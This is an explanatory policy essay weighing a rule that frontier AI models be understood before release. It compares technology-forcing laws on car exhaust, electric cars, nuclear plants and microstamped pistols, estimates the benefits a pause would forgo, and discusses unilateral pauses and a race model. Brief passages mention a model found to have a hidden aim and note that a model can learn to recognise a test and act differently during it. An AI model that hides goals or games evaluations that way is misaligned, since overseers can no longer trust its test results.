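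Almost all car makers adopted catalytic converters in 1975 (Chen, Abeles and colleagues, *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change*, 2004). But the original limits were repeatedly delayed. In June 1975 President Ford asked Congress to keep the existing standards until 1981 (White House, *Press Conference of Frank Zarb*, 1975). In 1977 Congress delayed the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981, and loosened the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 grams to 1.0. About a third of petrol cars in the 1981 and 1982 model years received waivers from the carbon monoxide limit. The 0.4-gram nitrogen oxide limit took effect in 1994, eighteen years after the original date.

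Still, the law eventually worked. *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* (Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues, 2022) finds that new American vehicles emit over 99% less air pollution per mile than they did when standards began in 1967.

Chrysler spent only 10 to 16% as much as General Motors or Ford on emissions research, according to Chen and colleagues. *Regulator credibility* summarizes work by the economists David Gerard and Lester Lave, who suggest that Chrysler may not have believed regulators would enforce the law. Regulators also had reason to distrust companies' cost forecasts. Chen and colleagues found that the government's forecasts were usually too low and the industry's too high, and that the industry's were further off.

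### Airbags, from the same companies

In the same years the US government tried to force car makers to fit airbags. In 1970 its safety regulator ruled that by July 1973 cars must protect people in the front seats in a crash without any action on their part, which in practice meant airbags. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, call the two mandates close to an ideal natural experiment for a historian. General Motors sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags between 1974 and 1976 and then gave up. Airbags did not become compulsory for nearly 20 years.

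Gerard and Lave, in *Experiments in technology forcing* (2007), attribute the difference to politics and regulation rather than to the cost or complexity of the devices. The safety regulator could postpone its own deadline, so car makers had good reason to keep asking for delays. The EPA could suspend its deadline for only one year, and any further delay required an act of Congress.

Lee and colleagues think this explanation treats the technology too much as a black box, since a car maker can introduce a device long before the whole system works well. Their evidence suggests that regulation affects research. Patents on emission controls rose in the 1970s, fell in the 1980s, when Congress left the limits unchanged, and rose again in the 1990s, when it tightened them. But safety patents followed much the same pattern, so the weaker airbag deadline did not obviously stop the research and may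 mainly have delayed when drivers could buy airbags.

### California's electric cars

In September 1990 the California Air Resources Board told the seven largest car makers that zero-emission vehicles must make up 2% of the cars they offered in the state in 1998, 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. In practice this meant battery-electric cars. General Motors had shown a prototype that January, but the board did not know whether anyone could build an electric car with a battery good enough for ordinary drivers.

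Nobody could do so in time. The production version, the EV1, came out in late 1996 with lead-acid batteries and usually went well under 100 miles on a charge. A panel of experts had already told the board that better batteries would not be ready for 1998. In March 1996 the board dropped the quotas for the years before 2003, and the companies agreed to put a few thousand electric cars on the road as a demonstration. In 1998 the board let very clean petrol cars count towards six of the ten percentage points due in 2003. Car makers and dealers sued anyway, and in 2002 a federal judge blocked the latest version of the rule. The board rewrote it again in 2003, letting companies meet part of their obligation by building 250 hydrogen fuel-cell cars between them. General Motors took back its EV1s when the leases ended and crushed most of them.

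The mandate had failed by its own timetable, but the board never repealed it. Companies earned credits for each clean car, and a company with too few could buy them from one with a surplus. Tesla reported its first quarterly profit, $11 million, in early 2013, but would have made a loss without the roughly $68 million of credits it sold that quarter. Electric cars and plug-in hybrids passed 10% of new car sales in California in about 2021, eighteen years late, and reached about a quarter in 2024.

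It is hard to say how much of this the mandate caused. Subsidies and demand in other countries also helped. The lithium-ion battery, which made the cars practical, came from consumer electronics. Sony first sold it in 1991 for camcorders, and sales of laptops and phones paid for much of its improvement. The mandate probably did more to keep a small market alive until the battery was ready than to produce the battery. California later required all new cars to be zero-emission or plug-in hybrids by 2035, but in 2025 Congress revoked the federal permission the rule needed, and the state sued.

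### New nuclear plants in California

California's 1976 law on nuclear power set a condition for new reactors but no date for meeting it. LegalFix's *Section 25524.2* exempts four named reactors and bars all others until the state energy commission finds that there is a "demonstrated technology or means for the disposal of high-level nuclear waste" and the responsible federal agency has approved it. According to the Environmental Law Reporter, a companion section sets a similar condition for plants whose fuel needs reprocessing, and the legislature can reject the commission's finding. Companies may still apply in the meantime. Under the companion section, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Public Resources Code*, the commission must keep processing applications but may not grant a certificate.

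Christie (2026) writes in *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act*, a defence of the law on the Sierra Club's website, that the utility PG&E had hoped to build ten nuclear plants along the coast. PG&E fought the law as far as the US Supreme Court. Only the federal government may regulate radiation safety, so California argued that its concern was economic, because reactors with nowhere to put their waste might have to shut early and leave customers to pay. *Preemption*, a commentary on the ruling, explains that in 1983 the Court accepted this as a legitimate reason.

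The federal government was responsible for meeting the condition, and it never did. Congress told it to start taking waste from power companies by January 1998, and later chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to study. Nevada fought the plan for decades, and the Obama administration stopped work on it. The country still has no permanent site, as the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Moratoriums 101* concedes. Power companies sued over the missed date and have won billions of dollars of taxpayer money. Finland has dug a permanent repository in bedrock, which suggests that engineering is not the main obstacle.

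The bar therefore still stands after 50 years. Christie counts half a dozen failed attempts to get around it in the past 20 years. In April 2026 a committee of the state assembly blocked a bill to exempt small reactors. A second bill would have exempted designs that federal regulators licensed after January 1, 2005, but its sponsor replaced the exemption with a study. Governor Newsom signed the amended bill in September (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California’s fusion industry*, 2026).

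The law may have prevented less than its long life suggests, because American power companies have ordered very few new reactors in any state since the late 1970s. Ralph Cavanagh, who helped negotiate an earlier agreement to close the Diablo Canyon plant, says in Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026) that no California power company has had "the slightest interest" in building more, given the cost. The law may have lasted partly because hardly anyone was losing money from it. Serious pressure to repeal it came only when data centres started to need more electricity.

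### Pistols that mark their cartridges

In 2007 California passed a law to help police trace guns from the cartridge cases left at crime scenes. It required any new model of semiautomatic pistol to stamp a microscopic code, giving the pistol's make, model and serial number, on each case as it fired. The code had to come from at least two places inside the gun. The rule would apply from 2010, or whenever the state's Department of Justice certified that more than one manufacturer could use the technology without patent restrictions.

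The department certified this in May 2013. The inventor had been willing to let his patent lapse, but the Calguns Foundation, a gun-rights group, had paid a few hundred dollars to keep it alive. The certification covered only patents and left open whether anyone could mass-produce a pistol that met the rule. Researchers at the University of California, Davis had tested engraved firing pins and found that they worked better with some guns and ammunition than with others. The second mark was even harder to produce.

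No company submitted a pistol that complied with California's microstamping requirement. Smith & Wesson announced in 2014 that it would not put the technology in its guns. Older models could stay on sale, but for ten years Californians could buy hardly any new designs.

Two trade groups sued, citing a maxim in the state's civil code that the law never requires impossibilities. In June 2018 the California Supreme Court unanimously rejected their argument. The court held that impossibility might excuse someone for breaking a law in a particular case, but that judges could not strike down a statute on that ground. It did not decide whether microstamping was impossible. That August, a federal appeals court upheld the rule against a claim that it violated the Second Amendment right to bear arms. In 2020 the legislature reduced the requirement from two marks to one, but still nobody complied.

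In 2022 the US Supreme Court made gun laws harder to defend, and in March 2023 a federal judge, Cormac Carney, blocked the microstamping rule. California appealed but did not ask to keep the rule in force in the meantime, and new models soon appeared on its approved list. Later that year the legislature passed a new law that would require microstamping in pistols that dealers sell from 2028, if the Department of Justice finds it workable. The law also lets other firms apply for licences to make the parts. As of December 2026 the new requirement has not taken effect.

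AI developers would have no Second Amendment claim. If other courts reasoned as California's did in 2018, developers could not overturn an understanding requirement just by proving that nobody could meet it. They would need some other constitutional argument or a change in the law.

### What separated the cases

| Law | Was there a known way to comply? | Date | Who could satisfy the condition | Outcome |
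|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car exhaust, 1970 | Yes, the catalytic converter | 1975–76 | Car makers and their suppliers | Limits met, some many years late |
| Electric cars, 1990 | Partly, but batteries were too weak | 1998–2003 | Car makers | Dates abandoned, 10% share in about 2021 |
| Nuclear plants, 1976 | Partly, deep burial | None | The federal government, then the state | Bar still in force |
| Pistols, 2007 | Partly, engraved firing pins | 2010, or when certified | Gun makers | No compliant model, rule blocked in 2023 |

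Four cases are too few to prove which difference mattered most. But they suggest that a requirement to detect most serious faults by a set date would probably turn out like the electric car requirement, with missed deadlines and perhaps a useful result later. A requirement for a complete account, with no deadline, looks more like the nuclear law.

Car makers in 1972 had a prototype that met the limits, but still had to make it durable and mass-produce it. Interpretability has no such prototype, even for detection. The teams in Anthropic's 2025 auditing exercise found a hidden aim in one model, a single demonstration like the electric car General Motors showed in 1990. Nobody knows how often the same methods would fail on other models, and a complete account has not been demonstrated for even a small commercial model. As with the lithium-ion battery, the necessary advance may also come from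 outside the field. AI agents that do research are improving with or without a law on interpretability, and a deadline might mostly affect how soon developers use them for interpretability research.

The exhaust law was also easier to enforce because it set its limit in grams per mile, so two laboratories could test the same car and compare results. A test with planted flaws could give regulators a similar number, but they would still have to extrapolate from those flaws to ones that nobody planted. The EPA and the academy differed by a factor of three on a simpler extrapolation, from 4,000 miles to 50,000, but they could settle it by driving the cars, and nobody can run a comparable check on hidden flaws.

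A precise test can also encourage cheating. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised the official test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during it. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped expose this by measuring emissions on the road. Volkswagen's engineers had to write that software, but an AI model can learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it. The closest equivalent to a road test is watching the model in real use, which for the public version happens after release.

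### Deadlines and extensions

Neither of the laws that set firm dates was met on time, but the dates gave most of the companies a reason to start work. A deadline only motivates people who lose something by missing it. When the federal government missed its 1998 deadline for nuclear waste, for example, the officials in charge did not pay the damages.

The power to grant extensions seems to help if it is limited. Congress and the EPA kept the exhaust law in force by relaxing it several times, as the air board did with its electric-car mandate. Nobody could relax the nuclear law's condition without new legislation. But the airbag regulator could delay its own rule too easily, and did so for years. The D.C. Circuit argued in 1973 that a limited "safety valve" allows a government to enforce the rest of a rule more strictly. An AI regulator that could grant one extension, but needed a vote in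 Congress for any more, would be in roughly the EPA's position.

However, a one-year delay affected only a small part of a car maker's design cycle in the 1970s, because planning a new model took five to seven years. Frontier AI developers may release several models in a year. The harm from wrongly extending a deadline could differ even more. The court favoured the car makers because another year of somewhat dirty cars would do little harm. The same reasoning would favour refusing an extension for a model that could cause a catastrophe. The burden of proof would then fall on the developer, as supporters of waiting want.

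Late extensions would also raise the problem Ford faced, because a developer that had spent heavily to pass on time would lose its advantage if the government excused everyone else in the final month. That developer might be somewhat better off than Ford, since a clean car drove worse, while a model its maker can explain may be worth more to some customers. Phasing the rule in, as Ruckelshaus did in California, would reduce the risk of a last-minute retreat, and a government could start with the uses where a hidden fault would do the most damage.

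### What stays on sale and who decides

All four laws let people keep buying older products. This made the wait for new technology easier to tolerate, but also removed much of the pressure to end it. Gun makers could sell their old pistols in California and their new ones in the rest of the country. This disadvantaged their California customers in a less obvious way, because many of the older pistols lacked safety features that the state required of new ones. An understanding requirement that exempted existing models could similarly leave people with less safe products if newer models turned out to be better behaved.

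Frontier AI companies would have much more to lose than gun makers did. A federal rule would close the whole American market to their new models, and those models go out of date within months, so the companies would have stronger reasons both to comply and to get the law repealed. The nuclear bar survived partly because so few companies wanted to build reactors, which is not the case with frontier AI in 2026. Congress would therefore probably weaken or repeal an understanding requirement well before fifty years had passed, even if nobody had come to understand the models.

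The last difference is who can satisfy the condition. Car makers could do it themselves, and suppliers such as the catalyst maker Engelhard stood to profit if the converters worked. PG&E could only wait for the federal government to deal with nuclear waste. Gun makers could have kept working on microstamping, but as long as none of them complied, none fell behind a competitor in California. Developers of frontier models are more like the car makers, since they own the models and employ many of the people who study them. But they could also all fail to comply, as the gun makers did.

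California found a way around such a refusal before it tried technology forcing. A 1960 law made exhaust controls compulsory once the state had certified at least two working devices, whoever made them. Car makers said they could not have their own ready before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state certified four devices, all from outside suppliers, and the car makers then found that they could be ready for the 1966 models. Goodfire or another independent interpretability company could play the same part, but only if developers let it inspect their models, whereas the makers of exhaust devices could buy a car to work on.

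## The medical and economic benefits a pause would forgo

An understanding requirement would probably leave existing AI models on sale, as California's microstamping law did with older pistols. Doctors, programmers and scientists could keep using the models of 2026 and finding new uses for them. The public would lose only the benefits that newer models would have added, so counting all of AI's benefits as lost would overstate the loss from a pause.

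Many people have hardly begun to use the models they already have. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that the share of surveyed quantitative social scientists who regularly use coding agents rose from 20% to 40% between March and October 2026. That share could keep rising for years even if no new model came out.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) uses an economic model to estimate roughly how much AI could raise research output in a few fields. In statistics and computer science, current AI could about double output, while AI that could do every step that isn't physical might raise it 15- or 16-fold. A pause would still allow the doubling but would forgo the additional gain. These figures are scenarios rather than forecasts, and they come from a company that sells AI models.

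Specialised scientific systems, such as the protein model AlphaFold, might be exempt from the rule because they are not general-purpose. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, found that scientists use specialised models about as much as coding assistants. They use the specialised models for predictions and simulations in their own field, and general models for analysis, coding and writing. Under a pause, scientists would keep both, but the general models would stop improving.

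If the rule covered only release, developers could still use unreleased models in their own medical research. That would preserve some of the benefit but put universities and drug companies at a disadvantage.

### Amodei's forecast for medicine

In his September essay, Amodei says that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He gave his reasons in an earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, but there he counted the years from the arrival of "powerful AI", meaning millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for weeks. In September he counted from the time of writing, presumably because he thinks such AI is close.

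Amodei argues that more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. A small number of researchers make most of these discoveries, often later than they could have. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool. Amodei infers that talent is in short supply, and that powerful AI could speed up such discoveries at least tenfold. Medicine would then make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He doesn't expect a hundredfold gain because cells and animals take time to grow, and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

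One objection is that new drugs would still need trials. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an estimate that the three phases of cancer trials take 10.8 years on average. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that developing a drug of any kind can take up to 15 years in total. If both figures applied to the same drug, an AI that instantly did all the work before the trials would save only about four years.

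Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. Researchers need a huge study to measure a few extra months of life, whereas regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. He thinks a year from start to finish is realistic for drugs that work very well. This is a fair point about some diseases, but the vaccine trials were quick partly because so many people were catching COVID that the difference between the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups showed within months. To test a drug that prevents Alzheimer's, researchers have to wait for the untreated group to develop the disease, which takes years however good the drug is. Amodei hopes better laboratory models will reduce the need for such waits. Factory capacity also limited vaccine supply during the pandemic, and many people in poor countries waited more than a year after approval for a first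 dose.

### More ideas than scientists can test

In a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. The scientists put most of that time into more research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports a survey of scientists in which 44% thought their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. Of those who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Hall adds that the researchers recruited these scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. In another survey, reported in Liao, Shan and Chatterji's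 *Science at the Frontier* (2026), 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but they were all on a ChatGPT plan for academics.

Randomised evidence is scarcer. Anthropic gave 400 social scientists two months of free access to its coding agent and followed them and a control group for six months. The scientists with access started 14% more projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers. Six months is a short time to finish a paper, so the extra projects may still produce some.

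As the backlog of untested hypotheses grows, good judgement about which to test becomes more valuable than before and extra hypotheses become less so. Newer models might supply that judgement. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* gives an encouraging example. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team spent most of a decade working out how some superbugs spread antibiotic resistance. In 2024 Penadés described the problem, but not the team's unpublished answer, to an AI agent called Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five ranked explanations, with the team's own first. A laboratory that had this list at the start would still have needed to run the experiments, but it could have tested the right idea years earlier.

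### AI-designed drugs in trials

By autumn 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, though its status as an AI drug is disputed because its designers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. In a trial against an existing pill, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients after 16 weeks, compared with 14% for the existing pill. The FDA's decision is expected in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

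Rentosertib fits the label better, because AI helped choose both the protein it acts on and the molecule itself. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Its makers took about 18 months to get from choosing the protein to a molecule ready for final laboratory testing. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a promising result from a small, short trial, with 71 patients treated for 12 weeks. Those on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more at the end than at the start, while those on placebo lost 20.3 millilitres.

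AI seems to help more with designing molecules than with choosing which biological process to target. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* reports that AI-discovered drugs pass phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 80 to 90% of the time. That is well above the historical rate. In phase 2, which tests whether the drug works, they pass about 40% of the time, much like other drugs. The sample is small, and some critics suspect that the companies picked well-studied proteins, for which safety problems were less likely anyway.

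Better phase 1 results would, on their own, fall far short of curing most diseases in a decade. The FDA puts the share of drugs that pass phase 1 at about 70%. If AI raised this to 90% and changed nothing else, about 29% more drugs would reach the market, which would still be a worthwhile gain.

These drugs are also weak evidence of what a pause would forgo. Chemists designed them several years ago with specialised tools, which a rule on frontier models would probably not cover. Amodei's forecast, by contrast, is about an AI that directs the whole of biological research, and no drug trial has tested that yet.

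### How economists measured an earlier delay

Economists have tried for fifty years to measure what patients lose when a law slows new medicines. In 1962 Congress tightened American drug law after thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly abroad, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. The amendments required companies to prove that a drug worked, as well as that it was safe. They also ended the rule that a company could start selling a drug if the FDA didn't object within a fixed time.

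The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate in 1973. Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year after it. Peltzman's statistical model of the earlier years, based mainly on the size of the market, predicted that the number would have stayed near 40 without the law. He estimated how much more patients would have been willing to pay for the missing drugs than the drugs would have cost, then subtracted the money the law saved by keeping useless drugs off the market. He thought this saving was small because sales of drugs from before 1962 had held up after doctors had time to learn whether they worked. He concluded that the law hurt patients about as much as a 5 to 10% tax on all their spending on medicines.

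Critics disputed both halves of Peltzman's calculation. New drugs had already become rarer before 1962, and they also became rarer in Britain, which had no such law. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. On that comparison, the law explains perhaps a factor of two in the American decline, and other causes explain the rest. Peltzman also seems to have underestimated how common ineffective drugs were. When the FDA reviewed 3,443 products it had approved before 1962, it found 1,051 of them ineffective.

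It can be hard to tell whether delaying a drug did harm. The heart drug practolol was on sale in Britain but not in the United States, and the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that it could save 10,000 American lives a year. But it also damaged the eyes of some British patients, blinding a few, and its maker withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s. Some Americans may have died because of the delay, since other drugs of the same type do protect people after a heart attack, but the delay also spared Americans the eye damage.

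In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers, which sped up approvals. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Even when they attributed all the harm from drugs later withdrawn as unsafe to the faster reviews, they estimated a loss of about 56,000 years of life. They could make these estimates because they knew which drugs had arrived early and what those drugs did.

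Nobody could make such a list for an AI pause, because the missing treatments would never have existed. The people who lost out would be hard to identify for the same reason. A parent whose child was injured by thalidomide knew what had happened, but nobody could know that a patient who died in 2035 had a disease AI might have cured in 2033. If the United States alone stopped new models, researchers could at least compare it with other countries, as Grabowski and his co-authors did.

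### What AI has added to the economy so far

Axios reported in November 2026 that the American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, an upward revision that it attributed to consumer spending and to business investment fuelled by the AI build-out. An estimate of AI's share of growth in the first half of 2025 comes from the economist Jason Furman, who calculated that investment in software and information-processing equipment accounted for 92% of American growth in that period. The true contribution was smaller, because companies imported much of the equipment and imports don't count towards a country's output.

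That money mostly paid for building AI, so it is a poor measure of what people gain from using it. If AI use had already transformed the economy, output per hour of work should be rising unusually fast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that it grew only 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, at the low end of growth rates over the past two years. AI may still be saving a lot of time that the figures miss, or that people haven't yet turned into extra output.

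Barring new models would also reduce data center construction, perhaps sharply, because companies borrow and spend on it expecting to sell better models. Builders and chip makers would lose income, and a sudden stop could cause a recession. In the longer run, the workers and electricity would go to other uses, so the lasting loss would be smaller than the lost investment.

### Why economists disagree about the future gains

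Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), gives one of the lowest estimates. He multiplies the share of the economy's work that AI will take over or assist in ten years by the average saving on that work:

$$0.046 \times 0.144 \approx 0.0066$$

So the economy would get only about 0.66% more output from the same workers and machines after a decade. With some extra investment, he estimates that total output would rise by a little over 1%. The 4.6% comes from multiplying two guesses: that about 20% of work is open to automation by AI, and that only 23% of that work would be profitable to automate within ten years. The 23% figure comes from a study of computer vision.

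Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula in 2024. Their middle estimate was that AI would add 0.68 percentage points to growth every year, about as much each year as Acemoglu expected over a decade. In 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would add about 1.5 points a year in the United States once businesses had widely adopted it. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued the same year that AI able to replace human labour in general could plausibly raise growth to 30% a year, though they warned against being confident in this.

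Economists get the low estimates by treating AI as a way to do today's work more cheaply. They get the highest by assuming that it will also do research, including research on better AI, so that each gain speeds up the next. The size of the gains depends heavily on bottlenecks. If people still had to do a tenth of all work at today's pace, and nothing could replace that tenth, output could rise at most tenfold however capable AI became. Economists have little data on which tasks will turn out to be bottlenecks.

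Acemoglu's inputs also came from studies of much weaker models. As of late 2026, AI agents often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, so his estimate is probably too low. The slow growth in output per hour is a reason not to raise it too far.

### The cost of a one-year delay

Suppose AI progress would raise output a little more each year for ten years and then level off. Let *g*<sub>k</sub> be the gain in year *k*, as a share of an economy of size *Y*, with no gain at the start. If everything happens a year late, people get last year's gain each year instead of this year's, and the total loss is

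$$\sum_{k=1}^{10} (g_k - g_{k-1})\,Y = g_{10}\,Y$$

because the terms in between cancel. A year's delay therefore costs one year of the full eventual benefit, whatever path the gains take. On the same assumptions, a ten-year delay would cost ten times as much.

Here *Y* is $32 trillion, roughly the size of the American economy, with no other growth and no discount for later years. The modest case assumes a gain of 1.1% after ten years, in line with Acemoglu. The large case assumes Goldman's 1.5 percentage points a year, which compound to about 16% over the decade. The loss would be smaller if developers caught up as soon as the ban ended, as Belrose expects, because people would then miss only the first year's gain.

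| Estimate of AI's benefit | Loss if developers catch up at once | Loss if everything stays a year late |
|---|---|---|
| Modest, 1.1% after ten years | $35 billion | $350 billion |
| Large, 16% after ten years | $480 billion | $5.1 trillion |

The last column comes to about $1,000 per American in the modest case and $15,000 in the large one. Both figures assume that the whole gain depends on new models. That assumption is almost certainly wrong for the modest case, because Acemoglu was writing about technology that people could already buy and that would stay on sale during a pause. If his estimate is right, a year without new models might cost very little. Goldman was writing about the AI of 2023 and its near successors, so much of the larger gain might survive too. A pause would be very expensive if growth depends on models that nobody has built yet, as Erdil and Besiroglu suppose.

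The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of the lives a delay would cost. Cancer kills nearly 10 million people a year worldwide, and Amodei thinks AI could cut the death rate by 95% or more. If he is right and the gains depend entirely on new frontier models, each year of delay would eventually mean about 9 million more cancer deaths. If those models would prevent only 1% of cancer deaths, the figure would be about 100,000. Trials so far don't show which estimate is closer. Even the lower one is large, and supporters of a pause have to weigh it against the lives a pause might save by preventing a catastrophe.

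### Who would bear the loss

A delay of a few years would matter most to people who are already seriously ill. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Someone in the same position in 2026 could die because of a short pause, while a healthy thirty-year-old might wait a little longer for a treatment they don't yet need. People in poor countries might gain a great deal from cheap medical advice and new vaccines, but they would have no vote on an American law that delayed them.

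The financial losses would fall differently. AI companies would lose sales and their investors would lose returns, which is a reason to be cautious about the companies' own forecasts of what a pause would cost. Customers would miss out on cheaper and better services. But some workers would gain, because they would keep jobs that newer models could do, or at least have longer to find others. For example, a call centre worker might benefit from keeping a job for three more years, even if the pause made the country as a whole poorer.

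## Whether development would move to less careful actors

An understanding requirement stops only the developers it covers. Others can carry on, and may gain the customers, staff and investors of those that stopped. Critics fear that the developers who care least about safety would then lead AI development. How likely that is depends on whether one company adopts the requirement, one country imposes it, or the main AI powers agree on it.

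### One company acting alone

A company that refused to release models it couldn't explain would soon fall behind. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which had just set the record on Epoch's index of combined benchmarks. Google also has one of the strongest public models. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have a lead of less than a month when it most needs one.

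Anthropic tried a similar voluntary rule and abandoned it. In 2023 it promised to pause training stronger models if it could not first put the necessary safety measures in place. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause even if other developers continued. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. It also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had become dangerous, and that one company could not achieve the strictest levels of security without government help. The new policy kept a narrower promise to delay development if Anthropic was ahead of other developers and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

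Critics took this as proof that such promises fail when they become hard to keep. A statement that the Center for AI Safety organised in November 2026 calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cite the February decision among their reasons. Anthropic still maintains that slowing down requires other developers to do the same. In June it called for developers to set up a way to pause if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage, but warned that unilateral slowdowns could backfire, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). It has since delayed one training run on its own, though only for six weeks.

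A voluntary understanding requirement would be harder to meet than the 2023 promise, and would probably last no longer.

### The dispute over stopping first

In the autumn of 2026, there was a long public argument about whether a company should stop anyway. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) criticises a position he names "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". He describes it as the view that companies that take alignment seriously must stop even if they expect the race to continue, that their employees should quit even if they work on safety, and that countries should restrict AI even if others don't.

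Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, would prefer a global pause lasting decades. In his fallback, which he calls Plan C, the companies that care most about alignment would stay ahead of the rest, then pause together just before superintelligence for as long as their joint lead allowed. They would spend the pause on alignment research, helped by the very advanced models they had by then. He calls this "burning the lead". A company that stops now would not have a lead to use this way later.

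The economics blogger Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, agrees. Extra monitoring and delays cost money, he argues, and only a company with a lead and some market power can afford them. If the leaders paused, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, so he thinks there is little to gain from stopping at once. (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post. Decker says his views are independent of it.)

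Three days after Alexander's post, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In the version Irving defends, a frontier company announces that it has stopped capability research, which could mean only its large training runs or smaller experiments as well. The company defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with rivals, and offers to adjust the definition as others join. Its staff move to alignment and products instead of losing their jobs. If nobody else pauses, the company starts training again.

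That last provision answers much of Alexander's objection, because a failed attempt would delay the company by only a few months. Irving thinks promising to stop if the others do is harder than it looks. The company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions, which companies rarely do. Stopping first gives the others something definite to respond to. But the company would still have to judge its rivals' intentions when deciding whether to resume, and they may say they are considering a pause for as long as it suits them.

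In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Alexander that people should prepare for the failure of a global pause, but expects that reasonable calls to stop will also help with the fallback. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the fallback itself. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik (2026) argues that it amounts to self-declared good people racing to build something dangerous before the bad people do, and that everyone in a race can think of themselves that way. In a reply quoted by Pace (2026) in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander said that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepts that the companies might fail to arrange one.

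Irving's proposal would stop training but let staff improve products. An understanding requirement would do nearly the reverse, stopping new products and possibly letting training continue. Irving's pause would also end within months if nobody followed. A company that adopted an understanding requirement on the same condition would almost certainly end up dropping it, because rivals that followed would also have to wait years for the science.

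### A model of the race

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a mathematical model of such a race, *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build powerful AI. Each has some level of ability and then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus *s*, because precautions slow the team down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

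How much a team will risk depends on how much it minds losing, which the model calls enmity, *e*. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who builds AI as long as it is safe. At *e* = 1 it regards a rival's safe AI as no better than a disaster. If the teams know one another's abilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, it chooses

$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

up to a maximum of 1. The leader can spend its lead on safety. It can go even slower than its lead alone would allow, because a rival that dislikes disaster won't throw away all its own precautions just to win.

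Suppose three teams have abilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and *e* is 0.5. The leader is 0.3 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. If it drops out, the next team is only 0.1 ahead, so it chooses 0.2 and the chance rises to 80%, which is the outcome Alexander and Decker fear. But if the abilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the leader's exit lowers the risk. The leader is only 0.1 ahead at first, so the chance of disaster is 80%. After it drops out, the next team is 0.3 ahead and the chance falls to 40%.

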